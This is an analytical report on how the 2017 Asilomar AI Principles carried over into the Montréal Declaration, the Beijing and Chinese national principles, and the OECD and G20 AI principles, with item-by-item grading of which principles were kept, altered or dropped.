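# The spread of Asilomar-style AI principles to China and intergovernmental bodies, 2017 to 2019

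## The Asilomar principles and the texts that followed them

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, company executives, lawyers and philosophers agreed on them in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. Most concern matters such as safety, privacy and human control. A few call for competitors to cooperate, and these matter most to people who worry about a race between AI companies, or between the United States and China. Over the next two and a half years, a Montréal university, a Beijing research institute, an expert committee under China's science ministry, the OECD and the G20 each issued their own principles. The exact wording of the original list and the way the people at Asilomar arrived at it partly determine whether its cooperation ideals spread into those later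 texts and then affected American and Chinese conduct.

### The conference and its drafting procedure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, organised the conference. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes it as the sequel to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. FLI first ran a workshop for researchers who had received its grants, and the main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. The scientific organising committee had seven members, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The sponsors included Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project. The programme began with jobs and the economy, moved to human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most mental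 tasks), and ended with law and ethics.

FLI chose the guests, and its list of attendees has about 160 names. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical history of the conference and its model, puts attendance at over 1,000, but that figure is almost certainly wrong.

The organisers began drafting the principles well before the Asilomar conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they read existing reports on the promise and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlap. They then surveyed the invited participants for improvements and additions, and used the replies to revise the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added several new principles, reworded others, and in some cases left two or more competing versions of the same principle.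 Finally, the organisers polled all the participants on every version. The resulting list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

Ninety per cent is a high bar, but it measured support for a form of words among people whom FLI had picked, and the wording left signatories room to differ. Item 19, for example, warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that he agreed with it as a scientist but that it bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close and so drew attention away from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville endorsed it because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017),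 written by a participant, called most of the principles "generic platitudes". He had heard from friends that people at some tables rolled their eyes at the exercise while those at others nearly came to blows over it.

He also noted that most of the participants were American or European, some with good connections in their own governments. When they discussed how to prevent an AI arms race, they realised that they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. He ended that part of his account by asking any such researchers to get in touch. The cooperation principles therefore came from people with few ways of reaching China, one of the two countries that a race would most involve.

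### The 23 items

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the list before the end of January 2017, and more than 800 people had signed it by the time the technology news site GeekWire reported on it that month. *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups the items under three headings: Research Issues (1 to 5), Ethics and Values (6 to 18) and Longer-term Issues (19 to 23). Because these headings group items by subject, calls for cooperation appear under all three. The table below groups the items by what they call for. Cooperation items call on actors to work together or to refrain from seeking a one-sided advantage, long-term items concern very advanced AI, and common-value items cover the rest.

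| Group | Item | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4 Research Culture | Cooperation, trust and openness among researchers and developers |
| | 5 Race Avoidance | Cooperation between development teams so that nobody skimps on safety |
| | 18 AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| | 23 Common Good | Superintelligence only for shared ethical ideals and for all humanity |
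| Long-term | 19 Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about how capable AI can become |
| | 20 Importance | Care and resources to match a possible profound change in life on Earth |
| | 21 Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected harm, above all for catastrophic risks |
| | 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself |
| Common-value | 1 Research Goal | Beneficial intelligence as the aim of research |
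| | 2 Research Funding | Money for research on beneficial use alongside investment in AI |
| | 3 Science-Policy Link | Healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers |
| | 6 Safety | Safe and secure systems throughout their working life |
| | 7 Failure Transparency | A way to find out why a system caused harm |
| | 8 Judicial Transparency | Explanations that a human authority can audit when AI plays a part in court decisions |
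| | 9 Responsibility | Moral responsibility of designers and builders |
| | 10 Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems whose goals match human values |
| | 11 Human Values | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| | 12 Personal Privacy | People's control over the data they generate |
| | 13 Liberty and Privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty when AI processes personal data |
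| | 14 Shared Benefit | Benefits for as many people as possible |
| | 15 Shared Prosperity | Broad sharing of the wealth that AI creates |
| | 16 Human Control | Human choice over whether and how to delegate decisions |
| | 17 Non-subversion | Respect for civic processes by whoever controls highly advanced AI |

A few items are borderline. Blue and Hogan read items 3 and 4 as a call for a culture of cooperation, and objected that conflict also has a proper place in policy-making. But item 3 links researchers with policy-makers, who are not each other's competitors, so it belongs with the common values. Items 14 and 15 provide for the benefits of AI to be widely shared but don't specify how rivals should treat one another, so a country could follow them by sharing the benefits after beating its rivals to the technology.

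Item 5 comes closest to the ordinary worry about competition: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Slate Star Codex explained the reasoning, which some of the political scientists and lawyers at the conference were working on. Suppose two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to reach it gains a huge advantage. Safety testing takes time, and a team that stops to test may lose to one that does not, so both will probably skip the tests even if each would prefer that both tested. A regulator could require testing within one country, but no such regulator exists between countries, so the remaining option is cooperation.

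The Race Avoidance principle covers the companies and laboratories that build AI but not governments. It is also narrower than its name suggests. Two firms could compete as hard as possible for customers and staff, and on speed, and still follow it if they cooperated to maintain their safety standards.

Item 18 has a similar mismatch between title and text. Titled "AI Arms Race", it reads only "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Such weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The item does not specify who should avoid the race, although in practice the duty would fall on states and their armed forces. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told the Future of Life Institute that this race was already under way, with what he called "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. He was concerned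 with drones and similar hardware of the time. The item does not cover economic competition or other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis or cyberattack, and it does not call for a ban on the weapons. GeekWire paraphrased it more broadly, as a call to avoid an arms race in "AI-enabled weapons".

Item 23, Common Good, is the only one of the 23 principles that mentions a state. Under it, anyone who builds superintelligence should do so only to serve ethical ideals that many people share, and to help everyone instead of "one state or organization". It is the most ambitious of the cooperation items, but it was also the easiest to comply with in 2017, when nobody had a superintelligence or was close to one. It governs the purpose of the work but not who may do it, so a government could build superintelligence alone and in secret and still claim to respect the principle, as long as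 it meant to share the results.

Item 4 is the broadest of the group because it applies to all kinds of AI. Its goal, "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency", is also the vaguest, and it covers only researchers and developers.

Read strictly, none of the four requires the United States or China to stop competing over AI in general, and either could try to lead the world in commercial AI without contradicting them. The discussion at Asilomar was broader and included a race between countries. Whether a later text shows Asilomar's influence can therefore depend on whether one looks for the principles' wording or for the concern behind it.

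### Soft law and the bodies that issued the later texts

All the texts discussed here are soft law, meaning public commitments that carry no legal sanction. A company that signs item 5 and then cuts corners on safety risks criticism, but no court will fine it for breaking the principle. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged this in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), where the organisers said they hoped the principles would supply "aspirational goals". A legislature's endorsement need not make the principles binding. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a record in an online collection of AI policy documents, contains the wording of a California resolution introduced in 2023. The resolution reproduces all 23 items and counts 5,720 signatories. Its operative part has the Legislature express support for the principles as "guiding values" and send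 out copies, and it creates no new duties.

People disagree about whether such commitments are worth having. Blue and Hogan cite critics who regard ethical principles as a way for technology companies to sidestep regulation and escape public scrutiny. Blue and Hogan trace the method to an earlier conference at the same site, in February 1975, when 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. The scientists avoided strict regulation, as many of them had wanted, but in 1976 their containment rules became part of the US National Institutes of Health's conditions for research funding. That gave the rules a force missing from a list of principles like the one the FLI organisers asked supporters to sign on a web page in 2017.

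Defenders of soft law point to cases in which governments later wrote it into statute. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* cites the OECD's privacy guidelines, which were never binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. That precedent is more relevant to the texts that governments adopted in 2019 than to Asilomar, because a government that accepts a principle can also legislate on it.

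The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly wealthy countries that agrees common standards on economic policy. Its AI principles are a Recommendation, and any government that formally accepts one is called an adherent, whether or not it is a member. The OECD (2019) listed the adherents as all 36 of its members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the United States signed and China did not. Both countries belong to the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released its own principles with the endorsement of universities, other institutes and an industry alliance.

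### The order of events

The Université de Montréal moved first, with the Montréal Declaration. It announced a preliminary version, based on seven values, on 3 November 2017 at the close of a forum on responsible AI, according to CIRANO, a Montréal research centre and one of the university's partners. After 15 public workshops over three months, with more than 500 participants, the university had ten principles, according to its *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. It launched the final text on 4 December 2018, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a notice from Mila, the city's main AI institute. The other texts followed in the spring of 2019.

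| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–8 January 2017 | Asilomar conference; FLI publishes the 23 items later that month |
| 3 November 2017 | Université de Montréal announces the draft Montréal Declaration |
| 4 December 2018 | The university launches the final Montréal Declaration |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Council adopts the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence |
| 25 May 2019 | BAAI releases the Beijing AI Principles (some press reports give 28 May) |
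| 9 June 2019 | G20 ministers adopt the G20 AI Principles |
| 17 June 2019 | Expert committee under China's science ministry issues the national Governance Principles |
| Late June 2019 | G20 leaders welcome the G20 AI Principles at their Osaka summit |

The Beijing AI Principles and the national Governance Principles are separate texts, issued 23 days apart by different Chinese bodies. The G20 principles, however, were drawn from the OECD's, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). China therefore accepted through the G20 a version of principles that it had not signed at the OECD. The OECD Council revised the Recommendation in November 2023, according to the same note, so anyone comparing the 2019 text with Asilomar needs the original wording.

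The order of publication is weak evidence of influence. BAAI released its principles three days after the OECD Council's vote, too soon for them to be a reply, and by 2019 enough organisations had published AI principles that a drafter could have come across most of the common values without reading FLI's list. It would be stronger evidence if a later text repeated one of the list's less common demands, such as cooperating to avoid corner-cutting on safety or keeping superintelligence from serving one state.

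Three questions remain. What did the later texts keep of the 23 items, particularly items 4, 5, 18 and 23? Which drafters, signatories and governments did the principles reach? What, if anything, did the principles change between the United States and China by late 2026?

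## How to judge whether a principle was kept, altered or dropped

Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center began collecting AI principles in early 2018, when a new set seemed to come out every other day. In the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls that she kept meeting the same vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents really were, and wanted a way to measure this. Anyone who compares the Asilomar items with the later texts has the same difficulty, because words such as "privacy" and "safety" turn up almost everywhere. A reader can't tell from these words whether two groups of drafters asked the same thing of the same people.

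### The grading procedure

A reader can compare an Asilomar item with the nearest clause in the later text by identifying what each demands, what the demand applies to (its object) and who has to meet it (its addressee). In item 5, Race Avoidance, the demand is active cooperation to avoid cutting corners, the object is safety standards, and the addressees are teams developing AI. Finding the nearest clause requires reading the whole of the later text, including the explanatory clauses under its headings.

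A principle counts as kept if the later text makes the same demand of the same kind of actor, even in different words. It counts as altered if the later text keeps the value but changes the demand, what it applies to or whom it addresses, and as dropped if the later text has nothing corresponding to it.

Most of the difficulty is in telling whether a principle was kept or altered. This can usually be settled by asking whether someone could obey the later clause and still breach the Asilomar item. If so, the item was altered. For example, a later text that called on governments to share their research on AI safety would still promote cooperation on safety, but it would alter item 5 because rival companies could go on cutting corners. A clause that demands more than the item still keeps it. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would satisfy item 18, which only calls for avoiding an arms race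 in them.

Deciding whether a principle was altered or dropped takes more judgement. A clause on international cooperation in training students contains the word "cooperation" but has nothing to do with safety or rivalry. If a text contained nothing closer to item 5, that item would count as dropped.

### A worked example: item 12, Personal Privacy

Item 12 gives people "the right to access, manage and control the data they generate", on the grounds that AI systems have the power to analyse and use those data. The item does not specify who must uphold this right, but the duty can only fall on the companies and public agencies that hold the data. In *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?*, an article for FLI, Conn (2017) quoted Toby Walsh, who called the Asilomar principles "a work in progress". FLI was presenting the wording as open to improvement, so grading a principle as altered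 does not criticise the people who altered it.

| Text | Nearest clause, in paraphrase | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Montréal Declaration | Everyone must be able to exercise extensive control over their personal data, especially its collection, use and dissemination | Kept |
| Beijing AI Principles | AI research and development should sufficiently respect human privacy, along with dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights | Altered |
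| OECD AI Principles (2019 wording) | AI actors should respect human rights and democratic values, which include privacy and data protection | Altered |

The Montréal clause does not list access to data as a separate right. But people can hardly exercise extensive control over the use of data they cannot see, so a company that obeyed the clause would in practice satisfy item 12. The declaration's privacy principle also goes further than item 12, for example by protecting personal spaces from surveillance and forbidding services from requiring people to give up control of their data in order to use them.

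A company could follow the Beijing clause by keeping its users' data strictly secret, which respects their privacy in one ordinary sense. It would still breach item 12 if it refused to show users what it held. The Beijing principle on informed consent comes closer to item 12 because it calls for ways to revoke data and services, but only in unexpected circumstances, whereas the right in item 12 applies all the time.

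The OECD case is the hardest of the three to grade. "AI actors" are people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's life, which covers most of the companies item 12 concerns. In many countries "data protection" is a legal term that includes the right to see and correct one's own data, and the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines contain such a right. A reader who gives the term its full legal meaning could grade the item as "kept". But the 2019 Recommendation does not spell out the right, and the United States, which accepted it, had no general federal data-protection statute at the time. An American company could obey the law that applied to it and still refuse a customer's request for their data, so "altered" is the better grade.

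These grades describe resemblance, which can have several causes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from May 2018, gives people rights of access to and control over their personal data, and the Montréal Declaration could have taken the idea from there rather than from the Asilomar list. A match is weaker evidence of Asilomar's influence if many other documents would also have matched.

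### What the published surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, conducted the best-documented count. They gathered 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 27 of them from four web pages that list such documents, and the rest through Google searches, reference lists and continued monitoring until 23 April 2019. One researcher labelled the documents with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 codes into eleven values and counted the documents in which each value appeared. The table shows their counts beside the Asilomar items that would naturally fall under each value.

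| Value | Documents out of 84 | Asilomar items it would take in |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 7 Failure Transparency, 8 Judicial Transparency |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 14 Shared Benefit, 15 Shared Prosperity |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 6 Safety, 17 Non-subversion |
| Responsibility | 60 | 9 Responsibility |
| Privacy | 47 | 12 Personal Privacy, 13 Liberty and Privacy |
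| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 1 Research Goal, 14 Shared Benefit |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 13 Liberty and Privacy, 16 Human Control |
| Trust | 28 | 4 Research Culture, in part |
| Sustainability | 14 | None |
| Dignity | 13 | 11 Human Values |
| Solidarity | 6 | None directly |

No value appeared in all 84 documents, though transparency came close at 87%. Privacy appeared in 56%.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., Berkman Klein Center, January 2020) compares 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar list, the Montréal Declaration and the Beijing, national, OECD and G20 texts of 2019. It sorts their contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, and human control of technology in 69%.

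The two surveys therefore put privacy at 56% and 97%. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of documents. Jobin and colleagues included narrow texts, such as a statement on AI in radiology and ten guidelines for chatbot developers, which had less reason to cover every value, while the Harvard team chose well-known general ones. Results can also change between versions of the same study. In 2019 the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic announced an early version in which just under half of the documents referred to human rights, but the share in the final paper was 64%. These figures are good enough to tell a common value from a rare one, but not to rank values a few points apart.

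The most recent of the three comparisons, *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025), is much looser. Younas used Linking AI Principles, a database introduced by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu in 2018 that now covers more than 100 frameworks, to identify ten shared concerns, including fairness, privacy, collaboration and long-term responsibility. He based the list on his "own interpretive reading" of the database's keywords. He gives no counts, so the list doesn't show how common each concern is.

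Neither Jobin and colleagues' eleven values nor the Harvard team's eight themes include AI races or very advanced AI. This suggests that the topics were rare, but not that they were absent. Jobin and colleagues took their categories from the literature on normative ethics, where a race between laboratories is not a standard topic. At least three of their 84 documents plainly mention races: the Asilomar list; the trade-union federation UNI Global Union's ten principles, which call for a ban on an AI arms race; and OpenAI's 2018 charter, which warns against a competitive race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most mental tasks).

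### Counting and close reading

Counting applies one set of rules to many documents, and other people can repeat it. It also shows what is common, which comparing two texts cannot. But one category can include quite different demands. Items 7 and 8, on the causes of harm and on court decisions, would both count toward transparency, as would a promise to publish source code.

Item 5 of the Asilomar list is about rival developers cooperating on safety. When Jobin and colleagues describe how documents propose to prevent harm, they mention "active cooperation across disciplines and stakeholders" and cite the Asilomar list next to guidelines from the European Commission's expert group and the software company SAP, and a Council of Europe charter on AI in courts. That grouping doesn't show whether later drafters took up item 5, because lawyers and engineers consulting one another is quite different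 from rival developers cooperating on safety.

Close reading catches such differences, but the result depends on the reader. Someone who hopes to find Asilomar in a Chinese text will tend to read vague clauses generously, and a sceptic will tend to read them strictly. Writing out the demand, object and addressee before grading reduces this bias, because anyone who disagrees can point to the entry they would change. The OECD privacy clause showed that some bias remains. Close reading also doesn't show how common a principle is, so a perfect match on safety can seem more significant than it is when 60 of 84 documents contain something on avoiding harm.

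The next three sections therefore use close reading to grade the items and the published counts to decide how much each grade matters.

### Did the world converge?

Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging around transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but they found that the issuers of the documents disagreed about what these values meant, why they mattered, to whom they applied and how to put them into practice. For example, companies mostly proposed technical fixes for transparency, while data-protection offices and non-profit organisations preferred audits. Some demands also conflicted. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data, the goal of item 12.

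The word "global" is even less justified. Jobin and colleagues searched for documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and none of the 84 came from a Chinese issuer. They acknowledged the language bias and the absence of African and South American countries. Their search also ended before the OECD, Beijing, national and G20 texts came out, so the Montréal Declaration is the only later text in the sample. Two of the four web pages they started from belonged to FLI. The survey is good evidence of what was common in Western documents up to early 2019, but it provides no evidence about whether Chinese drafters agreed.

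The Harvard study includes Chinese texts, and its authors described a growing consensus. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a comment on the study, the educational technologist Stephen Downes accepts that it seems at first to document convergence, but points to its warning of a "wide and thorny gap" between stating such concepts and achieving them. His objection concerns conduct, so the documents could still agree even if he is right.

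Younas attributes convergence to contact between cultures, which he says produces shared values. He writes that many frameworks refer to or echo others, which would be valuable evidence of spread if he listed which ones, but he doesn't. The frameworks could also agree because every drafter faced the same complaints about biased or opaque software.

### How much a match is worth

The grades deserve unequal weight because a match on a common principle is weak evidence of borrowing. A match should multiply the odds that a text's drafters drew on Asilomar by the ratio of how often borrowers would include the item to how often other drafters would. Suppose borrowers always included a privacy clause. Since 56% of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey mention privacy, a match multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.56, or about 1.8. With the Harvard figure of 97%, the multiplier is only 1.03.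 For transparency, using Jobin and colleagues' count, it is 1.15.

Race clauses appear in at least about three of 84 documents. If only half of all borrowers would keep such a clause, finding one multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.5/0.036, or about 14. These inputs are rough, but even if race clauses appeared in three times as many documents, the multiplier would be between 4 and 5. One race clause, such as the one in the Beijing AI Principles, is therefore better evidence of spread than a full set of matches on safety, privacy and fairness.

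Under the same assumptions, a missing cooperation item is much weaker evidence. Half of borrowers would leave it out, as would about 96% of non-borrowers, so its absence only halves the odds of borrowing.

Even a rare match may not come from the Asilomar list. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed almost the same sentence as item 23, Common Good, so a drafter who had read the book could reproduce the item without having seen the list. The match would then show contact with the circle of people who worried about advanced AI, and only outside evidence about the drafters could link it to the conference.

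Younas argues that Confucian and other non-Western traditions do not treat the arrival of a powerful new being as a catastrophe in the way that much Western writing on AGI does. If Chinese drafters shared that outlook, a Chinese clause on catastrophic risk would be more likely to have been imported. But Younas reasons from broad descriptions of whole traditions and cites nothing that the drafters of Chinese AI principles wrote, so his argument is weak evidence of what they believed.

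### Errors over language and authorship

Besides counting a shared word as a shared demand, people often make the mistake of comparing only translations. In one Chinese version of item 12, for example, the translator wrote 权力 (power) for "right" instead of the identically pronounced 权利, and made the same mistake in item 11. The translator also turned "given AI systems' power", meaning "in view of" that power, into "when giving AI systems the ability" to analyse and use data. A Chinese drafter who worked faithfully from this version could produce a clause that looks altered beside the English item. Conversely, a translator who borrows a familiar English phrase can make a Chinese clause look closer to Asilomar than it is. It is safer to compare the original of each text and check which version the drafters are likely to have read.

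Readers also confuse the Beijing AI Principles with the national Governance Principles, which a government expert committee issued. Privacy is one of the national text's eight principles. It calls for protecting people's right to know and to choose, setting limits at each stage of handling personal information, and providing ways to withdraw permission to use it. This is much closer to item 12 than the phrase in the Beijing text. Confusing the two texts would credit the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with a fuller commitment on privacy than it made. The mistake would be more serious on races, because it would present a research institute's clause as a government committee's commitment.

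## The Montréal Declaration of 2018

The Montréal Declaration (2018) is much longer than the Asilomar list, with ten principles and 62 numbered clauses beneath them. It usually requires more than Asilomar on privacy, transparency and fairness, but contains almost nothing on rivalry between developers or between states.

### From seven values to ten principles

A committee of nine, most of them Montréal academics, wrote the first draft for a forum in November 2017. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, led the project, and the committee included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of Mila. The draft had one sentence for each of seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The Montréal Declaration team wrote in its 2018 report on the process that it had kept these sentences simple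 so that the public could interpret and complete them.

The workshops ran from February to October 2018. Some were three-hour "world cafés" in public libraries, and others were day-long sessions in Montréal, Québec City and Paris. According to the Université de Montréal, groups of five to eight people discussed a short story set in 2025 with a facilitator. In one story, a smart refrigerator sent a couple's eating habits to their health insurer. Each group named the ethical problems it saw, proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 that might prevent them, and then wrote a newspaper headline reporting that one of the measures had taken effect. The winter sessions had 45 tables: twelve on health care, eleven on smart cities and connected objects, nine on education, eight on justice and predictive policing, and five on the workplace.

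Participants thought that justice covered two different problems, so the drafters split it into equity and diversity. Participants also asked for principles on caution, explaining decisions and the environment. The drafters made caution (under the name of prudence) and the environment separate principles, and put the demand for explanations into a principle on democratic participation. They also added solidarity and distributed the old knowledge principle among the others, which brought the total to ten principles.

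Dilhac defended this method before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He argued that AI affects everyone, that experts alone cannot settle its dilemmas in a diverse society, and that the public will not trust a technology it had no say in. He also wanted industry to stop trying to write the ethical principles itself. At Asilomar, by contrast, FLI had polled guests it had chosen, including company executives.

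The Montréal participants were not a cross-section of Quebec, however. Of the 218 people whose education the team recorded, 39 held a doctorate and only five had nothing beyond a high-school diploma. More of them worked in information technology than in any other field. A team of 18 wrote the text, drawing on the workshops, an online survey and expert round tables. More than 2,200 people have since signed it, according to CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

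### The declaration against the 23 items

The grades below cover the ten principles and their clauses, but not the declaration's 35 policy recommendations, which the team aimed mainly at Quebec and Canada. Clause 9.5, for example, is the fifth clause of the ninth principle.

| Asilomar item | Nearest Montréal clause, in paraphrase | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Research Goal | Principle 1: AI must let the well-being of all sentient beings grow | Kept |
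| 2 Research Funding | None | Dropped |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | 5.3, 8.3: public authorities can inspect code and tests | Altered |
| 4 Research Culture | 5.10: AI research should remain open to all | Altered |
| 5 Race Avoidance | None; 8.5, on publishing faults, comes closest | Dropped |
| 6 Safety | 5.7, 8.3: strict tests before release, and checks possible at all times | Kept |
| 7 Failure Transparency | 5.1, 5.2: creators must understand decisions that affect people, and be able to justify them | Kept |
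| 8 Judicial Transparency | 5.2, 5.3: the same duty for all such decisions, with code open to authorities | Kept |
| 9 Responsibility | 9.1, 9.5: only humans are responsible, but developers of reliable systems escape blame | Altered |
| 10 Value Alignment | 5.7: people can check that a system does what it was programmed to do | Altered |
| 11 Human Values | Preamble, principles 2 and 7: human rights, autonomy, cultural diversity | Kept |
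| 12 Personal Privacy | 3.6: extensive control over one's personal data | Kept |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | 2.2, 3.1: no oppressive surveillance, and protected personal spaces | Kept |
| 14 Shared Benefit | 6.3, 6.6: benefits for all, with guaranteed access to digital tools | Kept |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | 6.3: economic benefits for all through less inequality | Kept |
| 16 Human Control | 9.2: a human takes the final decision on matters that affect a person's life | Kept |
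| 17 Non-subversion | 2.5, 7.5, principle 5: no propaganda or limits on free expression, and democratic control | Kept |
| 18 AI Arms Race | 9.3: a human must always make the decision to kill | Altered |
| 19 Capability Caution | None | Dropped |
| 20 Importance | None | Dropped |
| 21 Risks | Principle 8: developers must anticipate harm and take steps to avoid it | Altered |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | None | Dropped |
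| 23 Common Good | None on superintelligence | Dropped |

The declaration keeps most of the common values and makes several of them stricter. Asilomar's item 8 requires an explanation only when AI plays a part in a court's decision. Clause 5.3 of the declaration requires that public authorities and other interested parties always have access to the code of any algorithm, public or private, to check it. Under clause 5.5, the code of algorithms that public bodies use to make decisions must be open to everyone unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. On privacy, the 2017 draft gave people access to their data, and the final text replaced this with the wider right of control in clause 3.6.

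The shared benefit requirement also became stricter. A company whose AI made everyone a little richer and its owners vastly richer could satisfy item 14, but it would breach clause 6.3, which requires the benefits to come through reducing inequality. Item 16 lets people choose whether to delegate a decision to a machine, but clause 9.2 requires humans to make decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, where time and circumstances permit.

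Three common-value items lost part of their meaning. Item 3's exchange between researchers and policy-makers became inspection, so a company could hand over its code without ever talking to a legislator. Clause 5.7 alters item 10 by comparing a system's behaviour with its programming, which may itself conflict with human values. The 2017 draft was closer to item 10 because it called for people to "control the autonomy of computer systems", but the final text left this out. The change to item 9 is the most contentious.

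### Who is to blame when a reliable system does harm

Under item 9 of the Asilomar principles, the designers and builders of advanced AI share moral responsibility for its use, misuse and actions. Under clause 9.5 of the Montréal Declaration, by contrast, it is unreasonable to blame the people involved in developing or using a system that causes harm if the system has been shown to be reliable and was used as intended.

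The limit on blame in clause 9.5 is defensible because even a careful developer cannot prevent every accident, and people who expect blame whatever they do have less reason to be careful. The declaration's prudence principle still requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate bad consequences and take steps against them. Clause 9.5 concerns blame after harm has occurred, and it need not stop a court from ordering compensation.

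But a system can do harm by working as its makers intended. A program that estimates the risk of reoffending may perform as designed and still keep a man in prison who would never have offended again. The declaration's glossary widens the exemption in clause 9.5 by defining reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, so a system that failed 49 times in 100 would qualify. Clause 8.3 requires "strict" reliability before a system goes on the market, which should catch the worst cases, but it sets no figure. Clause 9.1 adds that only human beings can be responsible for decisions that stem from an AI's recommendations. Under 9.1 and 9.5 together, a person could suffer serious harm and nobody would be to blame. Since a developer could rely on 9.5 and still fall short of item 9, the right grade is "altered".

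### The decision to kill

Clause 9.3 is the declaration's closest match to Asilomar's item 18. It requires that humans always make the decision to kill and forbids transferring responsibility for that decision to an AI system. In one respect this is much firmer than item 18, which would allow a country to use autonomous weapons as long as no arms race followed.

Clause 9.3 governs the act of killing, whereas item 18 is about states competing to build weapons. Two armies could race to develop and stockpile autonomous weapons and still comply with 9.3, as long as a soldier stayed in charge of every strike. "Altered" is the safer grade for item 18, because 9.3 does not mention development or possession. Item 18 could be graded as kept if 9.3 is read as an implied ban on the weapons themselves, since there could be no race without the weapons.

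The omission is odd because at least one of the drafters was worried about states. Five days after the launch, Bengio (2018) wrote in an article, *The Montréal Declaration*, that lethal autonomous weapons were the issue that had concerned him from the start. He gave a moral reason, that machines do not understand the human context of killing, and a security reason, that the weapons could destabilise the world order. Clause 9.3 deals only with the moral reason.

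### Prudence without very advanced AI

The declaration does not address AGI, superintelligence or self-improving systems, so Asilomar items 19, 20 and 22 have no counterpart in it. The prudence principle partly covers item 21. Clause 8.1 calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses of research that could serve good or bad ends. Under clause 8.2, it is prudent to restrict open access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly likely and would endanger public health or safety.

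Clause 8.2 applies only when the harm is likely. Item 21 of the Asilomar principles calls for effort in proportion to expected impact, which depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose that one algorithm has a 1% chance of leading to a million deaths and another has a 60% chance of leading to 100. The expected deaths are 10,000 and 60, so under item 21 the first deserves far more attention. Clause 8.2 would restrict only the second. It therefore leaves out the improbable but enormous risks that worried people at Asilomar most.

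Clause 5.10 of the declaration keeps AI research "open and accessible to all", which preserves the transparency in item 4 but omits the cooperation and trust between researchers. Clause 8.2 also qualifies this version of item 4.

### What Montréal added

The declaration's first principle covers all sentient beings, including animals, whereas Asilomar's item 1 calls for beneficial intelligence without specifying who should benefit. Clause 1.2 forbids AI from helping people pursue their preferences when doing so harms other sentient creatures. The tenth principle, on the environment, requires data centres and other hardware to aim for the greatest energy efficiency, produce little waste and minimise damage to ecosystems. Asilomar did not cover the environment, and few of the documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey mentioned it. The same survey found solidarity in only a handful of documents,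 though Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that no other document had a principle of solidarity.

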